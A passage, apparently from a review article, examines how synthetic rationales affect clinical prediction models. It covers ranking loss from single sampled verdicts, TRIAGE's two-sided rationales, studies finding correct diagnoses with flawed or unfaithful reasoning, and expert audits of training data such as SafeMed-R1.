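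$$p(y \mid X)\,p(r \mid X, y) = p(r \mid X)\,p(y \mid X, r),$$

where the left side puts the label first and the right side puts the rationale first. A perfect model would write an argument for dementia exactly as often as the patient's risk warranted. Someone who sampled hundreds of rationales for each patient and counted the positive answers would get the right risk. But a developer normally samples one, and the model's estimate of the risk is then hidden in the choice between two arguments, where a single sample can't reveal it.

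### How a single verdict loses the ranking

An invented example shows how much this can lower ROC-AUC. Patient A has a 0.3 risk of dementia and later develops it. Patient B has a 0.1 risk and doesn't. A model that estimates both risks exactly and reports them ranks A above B, so the pair scores 1 in the ROC-AUC calculation. Suppose the same model instead samples one verdict for each patient, outputting "yes" for A 30% of the time and for B 10% of the time.

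| Verdict for A | Verdict for B | Probability | Score for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.07 | 0 |

The expected score is 0.27 + 0.015 + 0.315 = 0.60, with ties counted as half. For any two risks a and b, it is ½ + (a − b)/2. The loss is therefore greatest when the patients' risks are close together, as they often are for a disease with many weak risk factors. Sampling ten verdicts per patient and ranking patients by the number of "yes" answers would raise the expected score to about 0.87, but would take ten times as much computation.

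The illustration is more extreme than the dementia experiment, where the researchers read the weights behind the label and could have recovered intermediate values from them. How much of that intermediate range survives depends on how strongly the rationale commits the model to an answer. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured this in two models with no special training on rationales, which predicted whether each of 3,228 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. When the models answered directly, their confidence was spread between 50% and 100%. When they reasoned first, it moved close to 100%. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the lowest confidence for any patient after reasoning was 99.98%.

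Jang and colleagues call this risk polarization. They found that 71.7% of gpt-oss-120b's rationales ended with an explicit verdict just before the answer, such as that the patient was likely to die. The arguments were also one-sided. The model attempted the same patient ten times. In one attempt it listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, and in another it listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival. Both arguments were coherent, and a clinician who saw only one would have had no hint that the model had also argued the opposite.

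### TRIAGE and a rationale for each outcome

TRIAGE aims to put the rationale before the answer without letting it determine the answer. It first gives a large model the patient's record and tells it to assume that the patient died and list only the findings that support this. A separate request does the same for survival. If the model finds no supporting evidence, it leaves the rationale blank. For the invented patient, the first rationale might cite her oxygen saturation of 89% and high NT-proBNP, and the second might cite her clear CT scan.

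The training target contains both rationales followed by the recorded outcome, with no summary or verdict in between. Jang and colleagues include each example twice, with the rationales in opposite orders, so that the model doesn't associate an outcome with a position. Each rationale is written to fit an assumed outcome, but every patient has one for each outcome. The presence of an argument for death therefore no longer reveals the label, and the model has to weigh the evidence.

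After fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base in this way, the researchers trained it further with a modified GRPO while continuing ordinary fine-tuning on the final label. A response about a patient who died gets a higher reward if its risk score is well above the average for survivors in the same batch, and a response about a survivor gets a higher reward if its score is well below the average for patients who died.

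The most useful result on synthetic rationales comes from a comparison made before this second stage. The researchers trained the same model on three kinds of target, using P12, a public dataset of 11,988 intensive-care patients. They report ROC-AUC and AUPRC, which depends more heavily on whether the highest-scoring patients had the outcome. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.14, because 14% of the patients died.

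| Training target | ROC-AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.864 | 0.534 |
| Rationale for the true outcome, then label | 0.838 | 0.431 |
| Rationale for each outcome, then label | 0.869 | 0.564 |

The model in the middle row was trained on essentially the same kind of target as in the dementia experiment, and it again did worse than the model trained on the label alone. Jang and colleagues averaged ten sampled responses per patient, which should have restored much of the lost ranking, but the model still did worse. A different team thus found the same harm with a different model, disease and source of records.

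Writing both rationales removed the harm, but it is less certain that this improved on label-only training. The difference of 0.005 in ROC-AUC is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.010 to 0.015). The difference in AUPRC is larger, but the runs also varied more on that measure.

The complete TRIAGE method achieved a mean ROC-AUC of 0.873 over five datasets, four on deaths in hospital and one on sepsis. The best conventional model reached 0.870. TRIAGE also had the highest mean AUPRC, at 0.574, compared with 0.555 for the best conventional model on that measure. These gains are small, and TRIAGE takes about 167 milliseconds per patient, while the conventional models average under 4. The stronger argument for TRIAGE is that it provides an explanation, which the conventional models do not, with little or no loss of accuracy. Clinicians also rated its two-sided rationales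 as more helpful than one-sided ones, though no more correct.

Its largest improvement was in calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them will have the outcome. Jang and colleagues report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The mean error was 0.219 for the strongest earlier language-model method, 0.180 for TRIAGE after fine-tuning and 0.038 after the second stage.

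Nearly four-fifths of that improvement came from the second stage, so the two-sided rationales can't account for most of it. Fine-tuning used batches in which half the patients had the outcome, which tends to make a model overestimate risk when the true rate is 14%. The second stage used the true proportions and continued to train the model directly on the final label. A label-only model might have become just as well calibrated after the same second stage, but the published comparison with label-only training didn't include it.

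### Comparing these results with reported gains

Su and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one disease in one cohort, using models of seven and eight billion parameters and rationales that were not written by clinicians. A larger model might learn to write rationales without losing as much accuracy. The result may also depend on how the evidence is distributed across findings. If one finding provides most of the evidence, a sensible explanation will mention it, so learning to explain and learning to predict will be largely the same task. That may be true of diagnosing heart failure from a very high NT-proBNP, whereas dementia risk depends on many factors with small effects.

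The difference between formats also depends on the measure. In the dementia experiment, it was much smaller on F1 than on ROC-AUC. F1 is calculated only from the final yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't change when a model gets worse at ranking patients who received the same answer. A hospital needs the ranking to choose 50 patients to phone, but a program can assign diagnosis codes using only the answers.

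This helps to explain why other studies report gains. Cao and colleagues compared ReMedi with label-only fine-tuning and found a large advantage for rationales, but measured the accuracy of the final answers. ReMedi also keeps many rationales that the model wrote without seeing the outcome, so the model learns from text closer to what it will write in use.

Zelikman and colleagues compared STaR with training on labels alone and found that rationales helped considerably on common-sense questions. A good argument can establish the answer to such a question, but not whether someone will develop dementia in the next five years. An explanation written after the outcome is known can make either outcome seem to follow from the record.

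Su and colleagues also cite reports of gains in areas such as diagnosis and the detection of mental disorders. How much these reports show about the effect of rationales depends on what each model was compared with. A model trained on rationales will usually beat an untrained one because it has also seen thousands of correct labels. To isolate the effect of the rationales, researchers need to train a second copy of the model on the same patients and labels, for the same amount of training, but without the reasoning. They also need to report both how well each copy ranks patients and how often it is right. Researchers made comparisons close to this for risk prediction in the dementia study and on P12, and in both, rationales written for the known outcome lowered ROC-AUC.

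### What a label-first answer gives up

A developer who wants predictions with explanations could avoid the mismatch between training and use by having the model give the label before the rationale. The prediction would then depend only on the record, and the program could read the risk score from the first word and skip the rationale when nobody needs it. But the long text after the label might still dilute the training signal.

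The explanation could also no longer inform the answer, because the model would already have given it. A rationale written first could influence the answer, though it might not. If a label-first model answered "heart failure" for the invented patient and then began to write about a CT scan that showed a large clot, it could not go back and change the answer. It would have to find support in the record for a diagnosis that was already fixed, as GPT-4o did when it wrote rationales for EHR-R1.

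## Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning

In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) had rheumatologists check explanations written after the diagnosis was fixed. The researchers report that their best model diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis correctly about 95% of the time, but that the rheumatologists judged nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect. The two figures come from different groups of patients, and the second is hard to reconstruct. The study still documents correct diagnoses with medically unsound explanations, which testing accuracy alone would have missed.

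### Explaining rheumatoid arthritis

In rheumatoid arthritis, the immune system attacks the joints, often the small ones in the hands and feet. The researchers collected the records of 160 patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. Medical staff filled in a form with each patient about pain, stiffness, rashes and earlier illnesses, and a doctor's final diagnosis served as the correct answer. Six models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had to decide whether each patient had the disease. Each model worked in four setups: alone, with similar past cases, with those cases and two copies of the model reviewing the patient in turn, and with those cases and three copies.

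The researchers measured accuracy on 60 patients. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, apparently scored the 95% in the setup with two copies, which would mean 57 correct diagnoses. GPT-4o scored 76% in the same setup. Because 85% of the patients in the collection had the disease, a program that diagnosed everyone with it would probably have scored about 85%.

Experts reviewed the explanations for only 10 patients, five with the disease and five without. They rated each explanation as correct or as having a minor or major flaw. Maharana and colleagues don't report whether the experts knew which model had written each explanation. The table gives the results for the two models that the researchers examined in all four setups, with 10 patients per model in each setup.

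| Setup | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct diagnoses | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct explanations | GPT-4o: correct diagnoses | GPT-4o: correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 9 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| With past cases | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Two copies | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Three copies | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

Together, these setups produced 71 correct diagnoses out of 80 but only 24 fully correct explanations, leaving 70% of explanations with some flaw. The published 68% is close to this, so it probably includes explanations with only minor flaws. Counting only major flaws gives a lower figure, 48% for Gemini (19 of 40 explanations).

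Working alone, Gemini diagnosed nine patients correctly and wrote one fully correct explanation, so at least eight of its correct diagnoses came with a flawed explanation. The proportions are very uncertain because there were so few patients. Four correct explanations out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

One faulty explanation concerns a 45-year-old woman with pain in her right wrist and hand that got worse with activity and better with rest. GPT-4o cited this pattern as support for rheumatoid arthritis, but it counts against the disease. Joints with rheumatoid arthritis typically hurt more after rest and improve with movement, and the prompt had included this fact. The experts found a major flaw in GPT-4o's explanation and in one by Gemini with the same mistake. The diagnosis was still correct, and probably easy, because the form recorded that the woman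 had already been diagnosed with rheumatoid arthritis.

Even an explanation with a minor flaw could contain very poor arguments. Gemini, which had past cases to consult, correctly concluded that a 39-year-old woman did not have the disease, but one of its reasons was that the past cases described patients aged 49.

Maharana and colleagues describe the models as using incorrect reasoning to arrive at correct answers, but their method can't show this. The models gave their diagnoses in response to a prompt with instructions to write nothing else. A separate prompt supplied a diagnosis and requested reasons for and against it. The explanations were therefore post-hoc, like the label-conditioned rationales that GPT-4o wrote for EHR-R1, which makes the study more relevant to synthetic training data. GPT-4o was given the diagnosis and twelve clinical criteria, but still often argued poorly for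 the diagnosis.

*Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of newer models by several of the same researchers. They used 50 new cases for each combination of model and setup, and three doctors independently rated the explanations. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most correct explanations, 36 out of 50. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 had 28, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 10, and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had 6. Given this range, a single figure such as 68% can't describe language models in general. The highest diagnostic accuracy was 82%, in a collection where 84% of the patients had the disease.

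### DeepSeek R1's mistakes

An early analysis of the full DeepSeek R1 model was more favourable. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave it 100 medical exam questions from the MedQA collection, and it answered 93 correctly. They call this diagnostic accuracy, although some of the questions concern treatment, statistics or biochemistry.

A study of R1 judged the reasoning behind the model's correct answers to be sound. In one example, a pregnant woman has a burning sensation when she urinates. R1 rejected one antibiotic as unsafe in pregnancy, another as unnecessarily broad and a third because bacteria are often resistant to it, and correctly chose the fourth. But only one clinician, who was also an author, reviewed the medical reasoning, and the detailed analysis covers only the seven wrong answers. The study therefore doesn't provide a rate of faulty reasoning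 among the 93 correct ones.

Mostly sound reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. In one case, a clot was cutting off the blood supply to a patient's limb. R1 correctly inferred that the clot had probably come from the heart and that doctors had to restore blood flow urgently, so it chose surgery. The correct next step was heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing, with surgery to follow.

In another case, R1 reached the correct explanation for a baby's vomiting in its trace but then gave a different option as its answer. Moëll and colleagues note this mismatch, yet elsewhere they attribute the same error to "anchoring bias", meaning that R1 fixed on its first idea and ignored conflicting evidence. That doesn't fit very well with a trace that reached the correct option. Their account of a patient with flushed skin is also inconsistent. In one place they say R1 recognized that the drug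 niacin was the cause, and in another they say it attributed the flushing to a rare tumour. Reviewers evidently find it hard to describe what went wrong in a long trace, even with only seven to examine.

### Editing the question

A clinician who reads a rationale can spot a false medical statement but can't tell whether it affected the answer. To investigate this, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited questions and reasoning traces and observed the effect on the answers. They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four collections of multiple-choice medical questions, using 17 kinds of edit to the trace and 13 to the question.

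Their main measure is the Chain-Decoupling Rate (CDR). It uses edits that change a patient's age or sex, negate a finding (so that "reports fever" becomes "does not report fever") or reverse its severity or duration. The model answers the edited question from scratch, and the researchers check whether the new trace mentions the change:

$$\text{CDR} = P(\text{trace does not mention the edit and answer does not change}).$$

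The CDR was 72.9% across the 11 models whose traces were available. This excludes the three commercial models, for which the researchers had stored only the answers. The next table gives the full breakdown. We calculated its figures of 7.6% and 16.6% by subtraction from the published ones.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

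One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, which travellers can get when they climb too high too quickly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that develops in people who live at high altitude for years. In its new trace, the model first equated mountain sickness with the acute form, then discussed the treatment of that form and chose acetazolamide again. The trace didn't reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same, so the case counts towards the CDR.

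Keeping the same answer after a question is edited is usually reasonable. Acetazolamide is arguably still the best of the four options, and a doctor who noticed the word "chronic" might choose it too. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions, and both considered the original answer still correct or at least defensible in 98.5% of them. The CDR is meant to detect whether the model's written reasoning took the new fact into account before reaching the same conclusion.

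A good explanation by a doctor could also fail this test. If an edit changes the patient's sex in a question about a broken wrist, an expert may rightly consider the change irrelevant and not mention it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword rule misses evidence a model considered without restating. They also had a language model judge the traces by meaning, and the CDR hardly changed (74.3%). But no doctors answered the edited questions, so there is no human CDR for comparison.

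The mountain sickness trace discusses the wrong illness, which is a more serious fault than an omission. It could still be faithful. If the model overlooked the word "chronic" and answered the original question, the trace accurately reflects what the model did, and a clinician who read it could catch the mistake. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling a trace "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what drove it.

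A low CDR doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. Meditron-7B, a medical model, had the lowest CDR at 26%, mainly because its answers often changed even though its traces didn't reflect the edit. Its accuracy was 24%, about the same as guessing.

### Damaging the reasoning

Editing the traces tests more directly whether the reasoning affects the answer. The researchers cut a trace in half, deleted a step, changed a key word, inserted filler or swapped two steps, then had the model continue from the damaged trace. If the answers depended heavily on the traces, accuracy should have fallen. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. GPT-4o scored 85% with and without the damage.

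Nine of the models also answered the questions without writing any reasoning. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly. Llama-3.1-8B did 12.1 points worse when it reasoned first.

These results are strong evidence that the written reasoning wasn't necessary for answering these questions, but weaker evidence that the models didn't use it. The question stayed intact, so a model could repair the trace or work out the answer again. Changes in individual answers can also cancel out, leaving average accuracy the same. And many exam questions mainly test recall. A model that can recall that acetazolamide prevents mountain sickness gains little from three sentences about it. A long patient record with many weak findings might require more working out.

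Jiang and colleagues describe a related experiment by Afolabi and colleagues (2026), who removed reasoning steps one at a time from three commercial models' responses to medical questions. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, and those changes corrected a wrong answer about as often as they introduced an error. The experiment has a similar limitation, because if a trace makes the same point twice, removing either sentence may have no effect even though the model used the point.

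If the same is true of patient records, correcting a rationale may not fix how the model reaches a diagnosis. A clinician could delete the false claim that the invented patient's D-dimer rules out a clot, and the model might still diagnose heart failure for reasons missing from its rationale. It might also ignore a positive scan in the next patient.

The two clinicians reviewed 75 answers that changed after an edit to the question and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one case, the patient's symptoms resembled sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the model switched to a non-urgent answer after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

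### Evidence that diagnosis and reasoning go together

Other researchers have found that models reason very well by physicians' standards. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), physicians graded a model's lists of possible diagnoses, written reasoning, treatment decisions and other skills in five experiments. The paper reports superhuman performance in all five, and in a comparison with doctors on real emergency patients in Boston. High average scores for both diagnosis and reasoning make widespread nonsense unlikely, but they don't show how often a correct diagnosis came with flawed reasoning.

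Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, compared the quality of models' diagnoses and reasoning case by case. They gave ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the notes, laboratory results and scans of patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For 300 patients, pairs of specialists had agreed on a diagnosis and written down their reasoning. Three of the ten models then served as a "jury", scoring each response, including their own, from 1 to 5 for its diagnosis and separately for its reasoning. Bassett and colleagues found no sign that any of the three favoured its own diagnoses.

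The two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. The scores never differed by three points or more. The researchers report 3,033 scored responses, although ten models and 300 patients allow at most 3,000. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the close connection between the scores rules out superficial pattern matching.

This is the best evidence against the idea that accuracy and reasoning quality generally diverge. The patients were real and often difficult to diagnose, and there were newer models and far more responses than in the rheumatoid arthritis study. If correct diagnoses had often come with worthless reasoning, some responses should have received a 5 for diagnosis and a 1 or 2 for reasoning.

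But this correlation comes partly from the scoring method. The researchers scored reasoning by how well its causal story and key findings matched the specialists' reasoning, and an argument for a different diagnosis can hardly match. Suppose the specialists diagnosed the invented patient with heart failure because her scan was clear and her NT-proBNP was high. A well-reasoned argument for pneumonia would score badly for both diagnosis and reasoning. An argument for heart failure that cited the scan and the NT-proBNP would score well for both, even if it also wrongly claimed that the high D-dimer ruled out a clot. Both responses would strengthen the correlation.

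The jury also had no access to the patient's record, so it couldn't check whether a model had invented a finding. It may not have had the specialists' reasoning either. Bassett and colleagues write in one passage that it didn't, although their definition of the reasoning score requires the jury to have it. Without that reasoning, the jury would have had little except the diagnosis to compare a model's argument with.

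The study's figures suggest that the shared scoring matters. Specialists also scored 300 of the responses, and the jury's scores correlated with theirs at 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.66 for reasoning. The jury's two scores therefore agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with the specialists' score for the same quality. Random variation in the specialists' ratings could explain some of this, but the pattern is also what one would expect if the jury had partly graded the diagnosis twice.

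Specialists can miss gaps in an argument too. In one published example, a patient had sudden weakness on the right side and difficulty speaking. The specialists wrote that a CT scan showed no bleeding, so a blocked artery was the most likely cause. The model wrote that the scan "would help rule out haemorrhage" and reached the same conclusion without stating what the scan showed. The specialists still gave its reasoning 5 out of 5.

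The specialists' diagnoses were not always a reliable standard either. More senior specialists reviewed the 20 cases in which the models and the original specialists disagreed most. Judged against the senior specialists' diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists. The researchers chose these cases because of the disagreement, so the result doesn't apply to the other 280. Still, it means a model could have lost points for sound reasoning that led to a better diagnosis.

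To find out how often models reach correct diagnoses through faulty reasoning, clinicians would need to take only the responses with the correct diagnosis and check each step against the patient's record. Another option is to score each stage of a case separately, as Rao and colleagues (2026) did with 21 models on 29 standardized cases, according to Jiang and colleagues. The models were strongest at the final diagnosis and treatment, and weakest at listing the early possibilities. They tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still plausible, a weakness that a score for the final diagnosis alone would not have shown.

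### The role of synthetic rationales

None of these studies trained a model, so they can't show that synthetic rationales cause invalid or unfaithful reasoning. Similar problems appeared in both general-purpose and medical models, so training on medical rationales is unlikely to be the only cause.

The audit's results for two models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and a small DeepSeek model, come closest to answering the question. Xu and colleagues describe both as "reasoning-distilled", meaning they learned from reasoning traces written by other models. HuatuoGPT-o1 specializes in medicine, and a version of it was the starting point for ReMedi. The table compares both models with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size.

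| Model | CDR | Accuracy with original trace | Accuracy with damaged trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 51% | 50% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 80% | 55% | 56% |
| Small DeepSeek model | 51% | 60% | 60% |

One distilled model had a higher CDR than Llama, and the other had a lower one. The small DeepSeek model also had the highest share of cases (7.5%) in which the trace mentioned the edit and the answer changed, but its answers changed much more often without any mention of the edit (35.8%). Damaging the traces didn't meaningfully lower either model's accuracy. Training on long traces therefore didn't make these models visibly depend on them, but the comparison doesn't show that it made the models less faithful. The three models also differ in other aspects of their training.

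A clean test would train copies of one model on the same patients but with different kinds of rationale, such as label-conditioned rationales and clinician-corrected ones. A copy trained on labels alone would be a less useful comparison because it wouldn't have learned to write rationales. Clinicians could check whether each copy's explanations are medically valid, and researchers could edit the records to test whether the explanations are faithful.

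Training could plausibly pass on medical errors. GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that pain which eases with rest supports rheumatoid arthritis, but it reached the correct diagnosis, so a filter that compares only the diagnosis would keep the rationale. A smaller model trained on it could then learn to repeat the error. Su and colleagues suspected similar imitation in their dementia model, but nobody in these studies traced a particular false statement from a training rationale to a trained model's explanations.

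### Smaller and older models

Xu and colleagues could examine traces only from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, most of them from 2023 or 2024. Developers often train models of about this size on patient records, so the audit is still relevant to those systems. It provides less evidence about the large models that write synthetic rationales. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and damaging the traces hardly affected these models' accuracy. But the researchers couldn't calculate a CDR for them without the text of the traces.

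Larger models didn't consistently have a lower CDR. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a CDR of 94% and the 14-billion-parameter version had 72%, but Llama-3.1-8B also had 72% with only 8 billion parameters. All these results come from multiple-choice questions, which give a model a short list of answers that it wouldn't have on a hospital ward.

The rheumatoid arthritis study is also dated. Its error rates shouldn't be applied to current models, but it remains relevant to training data that GPT-4o has already written. None of the models in either rheumatology study, the DeepSeek analysis, the audit or the Johannesburg study came out in 2026. The Johannesburg results give some reason to expect better reasoning from newer models, although the scoring makes the improvement hard to judge. In the rheumatology follow-up, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 10 correct explanations out of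 50, while the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 36.

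## Expert review of synthetic reasoning

A filter that compares only final answers would keep GPT-4o's mistaken argument about pain in rheumatoid arthritis, but a rheumatologist reading it would object. In an expert audit, clinicians review rationales against stated criteria and can edit or reject them. How much an audit proves depends on how many rationales the clinicians read and what they can see besides the text.

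### The steps of an audit

An audit has six main steps, and some faults can get past each of them.

| Step | What it helps to catch or prevent | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a random sample | Common faults anywhere in the collection | Rare faults, and faults confined to a small group of patients |
| Hide the source | Scores that depend on who wrote the text | A preference for fluent writing |
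| Score against a rubric, with the record open | Wrong medicine, invented findings, missing steps | A sound argument that played no part in producing the answer |
| Edit or reject | Errors that a reviewer has noticed | Hindsight, if the editor also knows the diagnosis |
| Resolve disagreements | One reviewer's slips | Mistakes that all the reviewers share |
| Keep the history | Errors that one model or reviewer keeps making | Anything that nobody wrote down |

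Agha and colleagues have published a detailed plan for most of these steps but have no results yet. Three examiners, who wrote neither the cases nor the rubric, will score the written reasoning of models, students and experienced clinicians on the same cases. They won't know who or what produced each response. Before starting, the examiners had to reach an intraclass correlation above 0.85 on practice cases.

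Two examiners will score each response independently. If their scores differ by more than one point on any item, the third examiner will score the response too. Each item has only three possible marks, so this happens only when one examiner gives the lowest and the other the highest. The team will calculate agreement from the first two examiners' scores, because including the third examiner's ruling would make the examiners look more consistent than they were.

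Reviewers can also be swayed by an earlier verdict. For *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical models' unfinished reasoning, two clinicians filled in a form that displayed an automatic verdict on each case. Even when no verdict is shown, a reviewer may recognize a model's writing. The clinicians in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) had to guess which cases were synthetic. The researchers asked this to learn how realistic the cases were, but an auditor could ask it to test whether the source was really hidden.

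The rubric should score medical validity and record grounding separately, as *CLExEval* (2026) does. Reviewers need the patient's record to score grounding, and the experts who rated EHR-R1's rationales did not have it. Even with the record, a reviewer can't tell whether a finding predicts the outcome, which is why an expert could rate Su and colleagues' dementia rationales highly even though training on them did harm. Neither score measures faithfulness, which no reviewer can judge from the text and the record.

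Clinicians can also review the instructions for writing rationales before a model writes any. For *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), a panel of clinicians examined the procedure for generating synthetic training data, and their review led to four changes. For example, the developers began to require details of how an illness progressed and where the patient lived. They also revised their rules against outdated content so that these no longer excluded treatments still standard in poorer settings. Such a change improves thousands of examples at once, but someone still has to check whether the model followed the new instructions.

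### SafeMed-R1

Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) report a far larger audit in *SafeMed-R1*. SafeMed-R1 is a Chinese-language medical model trained mainly on multiple-choice exam questions with explanations written by a language model. These explanations are easier to audit than rationales for patient records because the question contains everything there is to know about the patient.

In the first pass, physicians marked each question and answer as acceptable or not. In the second, licensed experts scored each explanation on five criteria and rewrote it if it didn't get full marks. DeepSeek-R1 also answered each question up to five times. It failed every time on 6.4% of the questions, which then went to an expert panel. This test can expose a faulty question or a wrong answer key, but it doesn't test the explanation.

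The audit started with 362,130 items and retained 311,088. According to Ding and colleagues, 160 physicians did the work in two months, and at least two clinicians approved every retained item. That makes about 622,000 approvals, or 3,900 per physician. A physician who worked all 60 days would have given 65 approvals a day. An eight-hour day would leave a little over seven minutes for each, before subtracting the time spent on rejected items and rewriting.

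Agha and colleagues estimate that scoring one response on their 13 items takes 15 to 20 minutes. At that pace, 65 responses would take between 16 and 22 hours. An exam explanation is probably much quicker to read, and a question that tests one fact may take a minute, so the reported load is possible. But it leaves little time for difficult cases. The reviewers were also mostly junior. Ninety percent were residents, and nearly half of all reviewers were in their first or second year of residency.

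Even with two approvals, only one person may have read the explanation. One clinician could have approved the question and answer in the first pass, and another the explanation in the second. Ding and colleagues don't say whether this happened, and they report no measure of agreement among the reviewers.

Ding and colleagues' account of the rejected items is also confusing. The number of items fell from 362,130 to 311,088, a loss of 51,042, or 14%. Yet they write that 3% of the retained items were "removed due to irreparable issues", which can't be literally true. The 3% is probably a share of the training collection, which they say had 320,710 items, because 97% of that is 311,088. Clinicians therefore seem to have removed about 9,600 of those items.

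The other 41,420 items, or 11% of the original candidates, must have dropped out earlier. The first pass may have eliminated them for faulty questions or answers, but Ding and colleagues give no breakdown. Someone who saw only the 3% would think the unreviewed material was much cleaner than it was. It is also unclear whether the model was trained on the larger set or the smaller one.

The scores for reasoning structure are easy to misread too. The supplementary rubric gives 0 for reasoning that is disorganized or makes leaps, and 1, the highest mark, for reasoning that is coherent and stepwise. On this criterion, 94.2% of the explanations scored 1 and the other 5.8% scored 0. But the main text describes all five criteria as running from 0 to 2, and Ding and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning was a bottleneck, as if most explanations had received a middling mark.

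If the supplement is right, 94.2% of the explanations received full marks. The rewriting rule supports this reading. Reviewers had to rewrite any explanation that received less than full marks, so if the top mark had been 2, they would have had to rewrite all of them, but 81% of the items needed no edits.

The number of edits also depends on the reviewers' habits. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians reviewed scoring criteria that a model had written. Spine specialists rewrote criteria they considered wrong for the patient. Obesity specialists mostly left the wording alone and recorded their judgement by marking whether each criterion was met. An explanation in SafeMed-R1's training data may therefore have gone unedited because it was good or because its reviewer was reluctant to rewrite it.

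Some faulty items could also have passed the final quality control. Ding and colleagues accepted a batch if at least 95% of the items checked were satisfactory. If every batch had only just met that standard, about 15,500 of the retained items would have been unsatisfactory.

### Whether the audit improved the model

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the audited explanations and on separate material about safety and ethics. They then trained the model with GRPO on about 10,000 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the scores out of 100.

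| Model | Medical exams | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 77.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| After GRPO (SafeMed-R1) | 79.6 | 81.3 | 80.7 |

Fine-tuning raised the exam average by only 0.7 points, although the audited explanations were for exam questions. The gains in safety and ethics were much larger and most likely came from the material on those subjects.

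None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the audit, because Ding and colleagues didn't train a model on unaudited explanations. To measure that effect, they would need to train a second copy of Qwen3-32B on the same questions with the explanations from before the review. Because 81% of the items needed no edits, the two copies would learn from mostly identical text, and any difference might be small. Training a third copy on all 362,130 candidates would show whether removing items helped.

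A panel of two senior clinicians and a pharmacist also compared SafeMed-R1 with five residents on 30 invented cases involving drug risks. The model averaged 4.73 out of 5 for medical correctness and the residents averaged 4.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model did clearly better than the residents on medication safety. These results are encouraging for the model as a whole, but an unaudited version might have done equally well.

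### What a small sample can prove

Most developers can't hire 160 physicians and have to rely on a sample. Suppose that a share f of all rationales are faulty. The chance that a random sample of n contains no faulty rationale is

$$(1-f)^n.$$

If reviewers read 100 rationales and find no fault, the true share of faulty rationales, f, could still reasonably be as high as about 3%. This limit comes from solving $(1-f)^{100} = 0.05$, which sets the chance of finding no fault at 5%. In a collection of 300,000 rationales, 3% would be about 9,000 faulty ones. For any sample of n rationales in which reviewers find no fault, the limit is approximately 3/n.

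Experts rated 100 of EHR-R1's rationales. Even if they had found no faults, a collection the size of the model's training set could still contain thousands. To lower the highest plausible fault rate to 0.1%, or 300 rationales in 300,000, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 without finding a fault, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half, finding none in a sample of 100 is consistent with a fault rate of nearly 6%. The calculation also assumes that the sample is random. A developer who selects only rationales that are easy to read, or only those from the first hospital to send data, learns little about the rest.

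Faults in rationales about small groups of patients are particularly easy to miss. If 2% of the rationales concern pregnant women, a sample of 100 will contain about two such rationales. Reviewers could easily fail to notice that a model ignored pregnancy in every drug recommendation. The developer can draw extra cases from such groups, but must first identify them.

### Looking for hindsight in Med-Agentic

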